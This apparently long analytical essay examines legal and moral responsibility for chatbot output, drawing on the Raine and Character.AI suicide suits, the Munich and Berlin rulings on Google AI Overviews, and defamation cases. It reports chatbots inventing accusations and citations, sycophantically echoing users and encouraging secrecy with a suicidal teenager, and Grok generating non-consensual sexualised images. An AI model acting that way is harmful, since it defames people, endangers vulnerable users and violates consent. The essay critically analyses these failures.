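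OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the full conversations showed the chatbot directing Adam to get help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which prohibited use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent, use for self-harm, and bypassing its safeguards.

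Both sides' numbers could be right, since ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times while OpenAI took no action outside the conversation. Those referrals don't show that the chatbot handled the other messages well, because a reply that gives a helpline number may come shortly before one that encourages secrecy. Judging this would require reading the replies in order, with the flags beside them. A complaint and an answer are not findings of fact, and each selects the passages that help one side.

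When the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as the effects of safety training weakened. That is consistent with the concern about tests that use single messages, but it doesn't establish what happened in Adam's conversations.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints against OpenAI, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, that arrived within about a week in October 2026. Lawsuit counts are no better than incident report counts as a guide to how often ChatGPT fails, because people sue for many reasons and most people who are harmed never sue.

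### What should follow a flag

The Grok case was a failure to block. The chatbot carried out plain requests that its rivals refused, even when reporters stated that the person had not consented. A more accurate classifier would have changed nothing unless the company also decided to refuse such requests. The Raine complaint alleges a failure to act on what the company had already detected. Raising recall in that case would mostly have produced more flags of the kind that, according to the parents, led to no action.

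The difference affects what an audit should test. An auditor can test a picture generator by submitting requests and counting how many it carries out, as Reuters did. To test a response to danger, the auditor would need to follow the flag after the classifier produces it and find out who or what receives it, how quickly, and what they can do.

Acting on a flag is harder than blocking a picture because the action itself can do harm. Ending the conversation carries the same risk as a bare refusal, and telling a parent may save a life or expose a child to the person they are afraid of.

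Human review would be slow and expensive. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 reviewers working full time. Most would be reading private conversations without the users' consent.

A company could reduce the work by counting flags for each account over weeks instead of judging each message separately. A simple rule could detect a rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20, and that user would be reviewed before someone who had made one dark joke. The threshold would have to allow for novelists, nurses and people researching a relative's illness. Counting flags would also require the company to keep a record of users' worst moments, and some users would reasonably object.

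OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. The controls include alerts to a parent when the system detects signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. Human reviewers check each case before OpenAI sends an alert, and the alerts work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

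## Court rulings and statutes on whose words the output is

Whether a company must look for harmful output before anyone complains depends partly on whether the law treats that output as the company's own words. Legal protection for hosts is based on the assumption that someone else wrote the content. Courts in Germany and the United States have begun to consider whether that assumption holds for chatbots and AI summaries, and two German courts have reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

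### What host protection covers

The main American rule is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can be a co-author of some text on a page even if it only hosts the rest.

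The best-known test for telling a site's own content from its users' content comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 federal appeals court decision. The website matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It made every subscriber state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it offered an open comment box, where some users ruled out tenants by race or religion. The court held that the site had immunity for the comments but not for the compulsory questions, because the questions contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. The judges also wrote that a site that corrects a user's spelling stays protected, but one that deletes the "not" from a message saying someone did not steal an artwork has helped to create the libel.

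A company that loses immunity can still win its case. Roommates.com did in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws don't govern the choice of a flatmate.

Under this test, the note accusing the neighbours of dealing drugs is a fairly easy case, because the chatbot supplied the accusation that could make it unlawful. The note calling them vermin is harder. The user supplied the insult, but the chatbot moved it from a private complaint into a letter the neighbours would read, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was a material contribution.

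Section 230 has protected some text that software put together. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name and found a Google preview that joined the end of a court case about indecency with a child to the start of his own unrelated lawsuit. The preview suggested something false that neither case contained. Google left it up after he complained, but an appeals court held the company immune, treating the automatic trimming as ordinary editing of other people's words.

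Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal material it stores for a user unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so in practice most of a host's legal exposure begins with a complaint.

Suppose 100 of a million replies each defame someone, and five of the people defamed find out and complain. A European host that acts on all five complaints complies with the liability rule, with a recall of 5%. A company that the law treats as the author could be liable for all 100 replies, each from the moment it appears. If its classifier had 80% recall, it could still be liable for 20.

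Even the author of a false statement is not automatically liable for it. American defamation law generally requires at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. German courts can order a speaker to stop making a false statement without finding any fault. A court in Munich could therefore issue an injunction over a sentence that would lead to no liability in Georgia.

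### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on two AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). In January, somebody had searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested after the name.

Both overviews began with "Yes". One stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described customers who ended up in paid subscriptions without knowing it and a firm that kept changing its name to make itself harder to trace, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Both linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

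These texts combine two of the failures that classifiers have trouble detecting. The opening "Yes" affirms the suspicion in the query, and the invented connection is an unrequested addition, since the query named no other company.

The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

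Google argued that it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, and Google denied that this complaint had shown one. It also pointed to bad customer reviews of the publisher, and argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

The court rejected this and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. PPC Land, a marketing news site, sorts the reasoning into three grounds:

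- **Google's system used its own words and structure.** It affirmed the question, arranged the material under headings such as the features of the alleged scam, and gave advice. A list of links does none of this.
- **Some of the claims appeared in no source.** The court gave this the most weight. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies.
- **The victims would otherwise have had nobody to sue.** The linked websites had never made the invented claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that took some investigation to disprove would stay up.

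The third ground is about remedies. A court may reasonably hold someone responsible for a statement before anyone has settled who wrote it, and the only convenient defendant may not be the author in any ordinary sense. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence about authorship than its language suggests.

The court called the statements Google's own and therefore refused Google the DSA's protection for hosts. It prohibited most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to PPC Land, Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and customer reviews did not prove them. The court gave opinions in the overview less protection than a person's opinions, because an algorithm had produced them and nobody had formed the conviction they expressed.

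The publishers lost on two points. The first was an alleged link to a debt collector, which the court didn't consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The second was the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means. The overview had attributed this to "a well-known scheme" and left readers to connect the scheme with the publisher. PPC Land reports that the court wouldn't prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw. Implying a claim can therefore be allowed where stating it would be prohibited, and a classifier trained on the court's distinctions could miss implied claims too.

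### The detector that the Munich court had in mind

LG München I also suggested that Google could have found the error by comparing its summary with the pages it had used, though it couldn't be expected to investigate other people's websites. This check amounts to an exchange classifier that takes the sources as input along with the query and the reply. It would probably have caught the connection with the other companies.

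The comparison would also raise a great many false alarms. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct ones. In 1,000 overviews, about 510 would then be correct and unsupported. Even if all 90 wrong ones were unsupported too, a detector that flagged everything without support would have a precision of

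$$\frac{90}{90 + 510} = 15\%$$

Google could improve on that by checking only damaging claims about named people and companies. A check against sources would also pass an accurate summary of someone else's lie, because it tests whether the sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true.

The court left open whether Google's duty to make such a check begins only when someone reports a problem, because the publishers had plainly reported one. Headlines about the ruling implied that the timing was more settled. The court did refuse to limit the duty to *obvious* violations. If later courts require a report, Google's position on AI summaries will be closer to a host's than the phrase "own content" implies, although Google will have to investigate complaints that a host could have set aside.

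Acting on a complaint is harder for a generator than for a host. Facebook can delete a post, but Google generates each AI overview afresh, so it has to stop the system from making the same claim again in other words. Google argued that the offending texts were already gone, but the court was not satisfied because nothing prevented the system from producing them again.

### The Berlin ruling four days later

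On 1 June 2026 LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same kind of summary and rejected a perfume company's application against Google. The company had objected to overviews that listed cheap imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. It claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition, and argued that Google was creating new content of its own.

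| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | False and damaging statements about two publishers | Trade mark infringement and unfair competition |
| What an ordinary user understands | A complete answer that they have no reason to check | A summary of search results in a new format |
| What determines the content | Google's system, which only Google can influence | What other websites have published on the subject |
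| Claims missing from the sources | Yes, and decisive | None identified |
| Outcome | Injunction on most points | Application rejected |

Much of the split comes from differences in the legal claims. A company infringes an EU trade mark only if it *uses* the mark, which means controlling the use and making the mark part of its own commercial communication. A newspaper that reviews imitation perfumes writes its own review, but it isn't advertising perfume. The Berlin court could have rejected the trade mark claim on that basis while accepting that Google wrote the summaries. The competition claim failed mainly because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete.

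But the court also held, although it didn't need to, that Google neither presented the summaries as its own content nor adopted them as such, and that it had no decisive influence on what they contained. The Munich court had considered the same points and decided the opposite. The two courts disagree about what an ordinary reader takes an AI summary to be, and the difference between trade mark and defamation law can't explain that disagreement.

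The rulings can be partly reconciled on their facts. The perfume imitations existed and the linked pages did compare them with the famous brands, whereas the publisher's supposed connections were invented. A faithful summary could therefore be treated as relaying other people's content, and an invented claim as the company's own. The Munich court's second ground fits that rule, but its first doesn't, because the perfume summaries were also in Google's own words and structure.

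If courts adopted the rule, a company would need to know which sentences its sources support to tell whether it was a host or an author. It would then be using a classifier to answer that legal question as well as to detect harm.

The law firm Grünecker compares the two rulings in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and prefers Berlin's approach. It argues that treating every generated answer as the company's own statement could encourage excessive blocking. That concern is fair given how many correct answers lack support in their sources, but it doesn't answer the Munich court's point that the victim of an invented claim would have nobody else to sue. The Berlin court didn't have to address that problem, and the perfume company had expressly said it wasn't complaining about a failure to act after notice.

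Google said on 12 June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Both cases were applications for interim orders, which under German procedure cannot go beyond the regional appeal courts. The Federal Court of Justice could settle the disagreement, but it cannot hear either case in this form.

The question may also reach the Federal Court of Justice through unfair competition law. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes a ruling on that basis by the appeal court in Hamm, which allowed an appeal to the Federal Court on 12 May 2026. It also cites a Hamburg decision from September 2025 about a false claim by the chatbot Grok on how the campaign group Campact was funded. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful, but found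 that the one in its case wasn't false. Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging on liability for the company, but he doesn't discuss the Berlin decision, so he makes the courts look slightly more consistent than they are.

### Treating the chatbot as a product

American lawyers have sued over chatbots without first establishing whose words the output is, by arguing that the app is a defective product. Megan Garcia made this argument when she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI.

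On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. According to an Associated Press report carried in Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She still let the company base a free speech defence on its *users'* right to receive that output. News reports often overstated the order as a ruling that chatbots have no right to free speech.

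The judge treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She dismissed the claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reports. She didn't rule on Section 230 because the company hadn't asked her to dismiss the case under it.

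The judge also let claims against Google continue. The complaint alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to release the underlying model, after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its text. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a judge can't consider at this stage what Google later did to correct the problem. The judge assumed the whole complaint was true and found only that it described a case worth hearing.

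No court went on to hear it. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without a finding that the app was defective or caused the death.

A product claim changes what a company has to show about its detectors, because a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have checked ages, watched for signs of suicidal thinking or acted on its own flags. The Raine complaint raises these questions about OpenAI. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any one sentence was unlawful. But design is hard to separate from expression in a language model. If training makes a chatbot too ready to agree and it agrees with a despairing teenager, the fault is in the design but shows only in what the chatbot wrote.

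Europe has moved towards this approach by statute. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it wouldn't have helped the Munich publisher.

### Defamation suits in the United States

OpenAI won the first American defamation case about a chatbot to reach judgment on its merits, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. When he then supplied only a link, ChatGPT invented a different lawsuit in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized this was false and didn't publish it.

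A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the one person who read the claim hadn't believed it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. The Munich court took almost the opposite view of how readers treat such output, partly because the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable. Neither court measured how readers behave. The experiments on co-writing suggest that a general warning does little to protect people from a biased assistant, although they tested opinions, not false accusations.

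A second American case is still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's chatbots generated many false claims linking him to crimes and scandals. On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

Starbuck's complaint lists 22 outputs produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist and shot a man in the leg. The claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appears four times, but most of the others differ from one output to the next. Starbuck had first complained in December 2023, about a different falsehood. A Google employee corresponded with him, failed to get the problem fixed and told him two months later that she had resigned.

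Blocking the sentences Starbuck had already reported would have stopped few of the later ones. A more useful check would detect any serious accusation against a named person and require a real source for it. That check could still fail if it accepted the chatbot's citations without verifying them, because Starbuck alleges that Google's system invented citations as well.

Starbuck's estimate of how many people received the false statements came from the chatbot itself, which can be weak evidence. His complaint alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google answered that he was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, routinely makes things up. The objection is a good one, since a chatbot doesn't ordinarily have access to a count of its readers. But the claim that some third parties received the statements doesn't depend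 on that number, because Starbuck also says that his children and colleagues saw them and that two people approached him after reading them.

Google asked for dismissal on the grounds that Starbuck hadn't properly alleged damage, publication to others, or the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure has to prove. It didn't include Section 230 among its grounds. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, covers why that statute doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google's choice of arguments fits this view, but a defendant can leave out a defence for tactical reasons, so the omission isn't a concession.

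Adams decided very little about AI. Google had assumed for its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, and she took no position on whether it can. Delaware also lets a complaint proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Whether the statements were false, who read them and what Google knew are questions for later in the case.

These cases are few, and they reached the courts because somebody discovered the output, could pay for a lawyer and didn't settle first. A person whom a chatbot defames in a private conversation may never hear about it. The rulings are therefore good evidence of which arguments judges will consider, but not of how often chatbots invent accusations. They are also a poor guide to blame, since whether Starbuck wins may depend on who at Google read his letters, even though the accusations would be just as false and damaging if nobody had.

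### When the company says the user is responsible

The lawsuits over Grok's images raise the Section 230 question more sharply, because users asked for the harmful part of the images. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claims there. Other women brought a class action in California.

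Both sides can cite the Roommates.com decision. The court said that a site doesn't become a co-author by offering "neutral tools" that people use for unlawful ends. xAI could argue that Grok is such a tool, like a photo editor, and that the idea of undressing a stranger came entirely from the user. The women can reply that a photo editor's user makes the picture, whereas Grok produced every detail of the body from a short request, and that the picture caused the harm. The statute's wording favours the women, because a company that is responsible even "in part" for content counts as a content provider.

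X is also a host, which complicates this. If Grok made an unlawful picture and X displayed it, protection for displaying other people's content shouldn't apply, because the company's own software made the picture. If a user generated the picture privately and uploaded it, X would be acting as a host, although the pixels could be identical. A court would need a record of where the file came from, and the same information is also needed to detect whether the system added the harm.

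xAI made the opposite claim in July 2026, when it sued a user and treated that person as the responsible party. Musk took the same position in January, and most of the industry's terms of service take it too.

A user's guilt wouldn't clear the company. Courts regularly hold two parties liable for one harm, and a contract between xAI and its user can't take away the rights of a woman in a photograph who never agreed to it. Suing users could deter some people, but a suit can come only after a picture exists and somebody has traced the account. So many people were making these requests that suing them one at a time is a slow substitute for refusing the requests.

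### Statutes that name the generator

Legislators can avoid the dispute over authorship by writing the duty into law. China did this first, with interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 and give providers the responsibilities of a producer of online content. A provider that discovers illegal output has to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Further training matters because deleting one output doesn't stop the model from generating similar ones. An earlier draft required providers to prevent a repeat within three months and to ensure that generated content was true and accurate. The final version dropped the deadline and requires only effective measures to improve accuracy.

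Chinese courts haven't read the measures as making providers liable for every mistake. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a website to pay 10,000 yuan over pictures of the superhero Ultraman and to filter keywords so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce the character. Two years later a court in Hangzhou rejected a claim by a man whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university campus. The chatbot had promised him compensation if it was wrong, but the court held that the promise didn't bind the company and that the man had to prove fault. A provider can thus be the "producer" of a statement without having made it for the purposes of contract law.

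China's definition of illegal content also covers much political speech that other countries protect. A company that must police its own output looks harder for whatever the state has prohibited, so a rule that protects a defamed publisher can also suppress criticism.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, explained that a chatbot falls under the Act if users can share its output with other users on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography, in which case it needs age checks. This classifies AI summaries in a search engine the same way the Berlin court did. But a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and relies only on its own model could fall outside the Act, however harmful its replies. In January 2026 this gap made it harder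 for Ofcom to investigate the pictures that people made in Grok's separate app than those on X. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

British criminal law also puts responsibility on the user. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to request one. A request can therefore be criminal even if the chatbot refuses it. The prompts an input classifier would screen for this offence can be the unlawful acts themselves, although the classifier couldn't determine from the words alone whether the person pictured had consented.

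In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act requires public platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. This notice-based approach suits services that host content, but it would do little for a woman whose picture spread in the first hour, and it doesn't require the generator to refuse to make the image.

Minnesota's 2026 law on nudification, the use of software to undress people in photographs, targets services that generate the images. The bill its sponsors introduced in 2025 prohibited anyone who controlled such a service from letting people use it to nudify images. It defined nudification as producing an image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it. Litigation over the law was under way by September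 2026, and courts may narrow it.

A definition like that is unusually close to something a machine can test, because applying it means comparing two images, without guessing the user's motives or waiting for a complaint. But most of the bikini pictures that Grok made on X showed no intimate part in the legal sense, so a company could comply fully and still produce them.

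## Moral responsibility for text that a person and a system produce together

A court can hold a company liable for text its system generated partly because the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue. Moral blame depends more on what each party contributed, knew and wanted. Sociologists and philosophers had several theories about this before chatbots existed, and those theories lead to different conclusions about who is to blame for the note to the neighbours. In reply B, the chatbot included the user's word "vermin" in the note. In reply C, it invented an accusation of drug dealing and suggested posting the note in a neighbourhood group.

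### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles, which people usually assume one person fills. The *animator* physically produces the utterance. The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. When a press secretary reads out a statement, the press secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said.

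A host is at most an animator. Goffman noted that a speaker can share the animator's work with a loudspeaker or a telephone, and a website that displays a post does much the same job. A platform that ranks posts also affects how many people read each one, but it doesn't choose the words. Because a chatbot chooses words, it fills the author's role for whatever the user didn't supply. In reply C, the chatbot supplied both the wording and the sentiment that the neighbours are criminals.

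The principal is less clear, and may differ between the note and the chat around it. The note is a draft in the user's name. The chatbot acts like a speechwriter, and the user becomes the principal by sending the note. Until then, nobody is committed to the accusation. But if the chatbot tells the user "You're right about them", it isn't writing on the user's behalf, so the principal is either the company or nobody.

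There is a fair case for treating the company as the principal. Goffman's principal is someone acting in a social role, often on behalf of a "we", and a company can be committed to a statement that none of its managers believes. The Munich court similarly treated Google's summaries as Google's own statements. One objection is that a press office commits its employer because the employer authorised it to speak, and no chatbot company has authorised accusations against these neighbours. But the company did release a product that will discuss anybody's neighbours, which weakens the objection.

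Scientific journals have in effect decided that a language model can't be a principal. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) examines the four conditions that medical journal editors set for authorship. A model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the work and drafting the text. It can't approve the final version in the sense the editors mean, and it can't answer for the work's accuracy. The journals therefore require a person to do both, but no editor imposes that requirement in a private chat.

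Goffman also described how speakers embed other people's words in their own. Someone who reports an insult utters the word without taking the position it expresses. A reply that advises the user to leave "vermin" out of the note embeds the user's word in this way, whereas reply B uses the word directly. But the text doesn't always show that words are embedded. In one of Goffman's examples, someone asks what another person said and gets the answer "Shut the window". The question makes it clear that the answer is a quotation, but an output classifier would receive only the answer.

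Readers can also miss a split between the roles. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which applies Goffman to the workplace, points out that generative AI separates animator from author in ordinary settings where nothing signals the separation. People know that a press secretary reads other people's words, but the neighbours would assume that the user wrote the note and would hold the user responsible for all of it, including an accusation that the user had barely skimmed.

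### Taking part in a shared act

People can also share blame for words they neither wrote nor sent. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that individuals are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. His central idea is the participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in a collective end. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) illustrates it with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another the cheese, and each purchase makes sense only because of the picnic. Either friend can say "We did it" about the picnic, which Kutz calls inclusive authorship, while a person who can say "I did it" is an exclusive author.

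The user and the chatbot don't obviously form such a "we", because Kutz's account requires an intention and a language model may not have any. Instead, the user and the company's staff could share an aim, which is probably to produce a usable letter about noise. Neither aimed to make a false accusation. No theory of complicity is needed to blame a user who suspects that the accusation is false and posts it anyway, because posting it is the user's own act.

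Kutz's account is more useful inside the company. In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but remains complicit by continuing to work with the firm. In another, a pacifist called Miriam researches a technology with likely military uses in a laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

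An engineer who tunes a chatbot to get better user ratings could make a similar excuse. Users tend to rate agreement highly, and an engineer who knows this has reason to expect that tuning for ratings will make the chatbot echo users more. Kutz would count the engineer as a participant, even if one person's share of the effect were too small to measure.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies on psychology. He claims that people like Miriam can't sustain such a narrow description of their jobs, but some people can, because they are good at deceiving themselves. She asks instead whether the description is coherent given the aims and standards of the person's organisation. Her main case is an SS judge, but the test also applies to a company's account of itself. A firm that sells a chatbot as a skilled writer, then calls it a neutral tool when the writing harms someone, has described the product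 in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

### How much each party contributed

Kutz's principle determines who took part, but not how much blame each party deserves. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin tried to answer that question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They define complicity as a secondary, causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. In their view, people who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, and each is fully responsible for it. Contributing knowingly is enough for complicity, but sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the contribution worse.

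Reagle (2018), in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the framework as a formula:

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

$CB$ is how blameworthy the contributor is. $BF$ is how bad the main wrong is, $CF$ is the size of the contribution, and $SP$ is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. $RF$ is the contributor's responsibility for contributing. It requires that they acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, $RF$ is zero and so is the blame. These quantities have no established units, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how they combine.

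The formula has no term for how much blame the main wrongdoer deserves. In one of the book's cases, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. The same reasoning applies if the person who posts the accusation is 14, or in the middle of a manic episode. The company's responsibility isn't reduced by that person's diminished responsibility or, in other cases, by a user's malice.

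Echoing is a borderline case for this theory. Lepora and Goodin distinguish contributing to a wrong from condoning it or tacitly assenting to it, which can be shabby but is complicity only if it encourages the wrong. "You're right about them" looks like assent, but it contributes to the wrong if it makes a user more likely to send an insulting note. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who got affirming advice were less willing to repair a quarrel than people who got disapproving advice.

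Some of the factors leave evidence in a conversation, and others don't. The table applies them to reply C.

| Factor | What a detector could observe | What it couldn't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | An accusation of crime against identifiable people | Whether it is true, and whom it hurt |
| How essential the contribution was | Whether the accusation first appeared in the chatbot's reply | Whether the user would have made it anyway |
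| Proximity to the harm | Whether the note is ready to send | Whether the user sent it or rewrote it first |
| Reversibility | Whether the reply invited the user to check the claim | Whether anyone could undo the damage after posting |
| Role in planning | Who suggested the neighbourhood group | Plans the user made elsewhere |
| Voluntariness | Any pressure the user mentions | Pressure the user keeps quiet about |
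| Knowledge | Doubts the user expresses | Whether the user read the accusation, and what the company's staff knew |
| Shared purpose | Aims the user states | Aims the user hides |

Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong couldn't have happened without it in any similar situation. A log records only the situation that occurred. A company could learn a little more by generating 100 replies to the same message. If two of them contained an accusation, the company would know roughly how often its model adds one, but not whether the user would have thought of the accusation alone.

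The company's knowledge matters most, because without it there is no blame. Evidence of what the company knew is in test results, complaints and internal messages. An auditor with every conversation but none of those documents could judge how much the product contributed to a harm, but not whether anyone at the company was to blame.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

A company might reply that it couldn't have known, because nobody can predict what a learning system will do. Matthias (2004) gave the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap*. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns a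 house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic in the building. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly blamed for what it does.

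The lift keeps learning while it works, but a chatbot's underlying model generally stays the same between updates, even if the app stores notes about the user. The company can therefore test the model before releasing it. Matthias's argument still partly applies, because nobody can simply look inside a neural network and read off what it has learned, and no company can try every message that users might send.

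*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to language models and lists sycophancy among the features that produce a gap. It adds that developers, designers, service providers and users can each point to the system's complexity to play down their part. This difficulty is real but doesn't come from machine learning. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, treats it separately as the "problem of many hands", which can arise wherever many people contribute to an outcome.

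### Replies to the gap argument

Königs defines a responsibility gap narrowly, as a case where nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system does and the system's autonomy is the reason. He points out that autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted or controlled what it did, but she is still to blame because she didn't take reasonable care. A gap could arise only where everyone had been careful, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say when that happens, though he doesn't claim that it never does.

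Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument that there is no responsibility gap in either of two cases. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then the demand for somebody to blame is mistaken.

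The neighbours would have reason to be dissatisfied with this argument. Matthias worried that a serious harm might leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame, and Tigard accepts that possibility but declines to call it a gap. More constructively, Tigard claims that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with much of this and notes that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control. If such gaps removed all responsibility, nobody could be responsible for much. The paper also supplies a justification that it finds missing in Tigard. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it argues that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. This reasoning applies quite well to chatbot companies, because a company can respond to criticism by retraining its model.

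### Failures that companies already know about

The gap argument now applies poorly to echoing. Dinan and colleagues described the "yea-sayer" effect in 2021, and researchers have since built benchmarks to measure it. A company can estimate how often its model writes things like "You're right about them", even though it can't predict which users will read them.

The same is true of invented accusations. Suppose a model adds one to 1 in 100,000 letters, and that users ask for a million letters. The company should expect about ten false accusations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

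$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He allows that people can predict a learning machine statistically, but says that a statistic doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle the question of responsibility. He is right about the individual letter, which nobody chose. But somebody decided to release a model with that error rate, and they needed the statistic to make that decision responsibly.

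Matthias concedes part of this in other footnotes, where he writes that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers. He also writes that when people know a machine's limits beforehand, society as a whole has decided to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits. The neighbours may never have used a chatbot, and could fairly question whether they agreed to that. Even if the benefits outweigh the risks, Lepora and Goodin would describe the release as a lesser evil that still involves some wrong.

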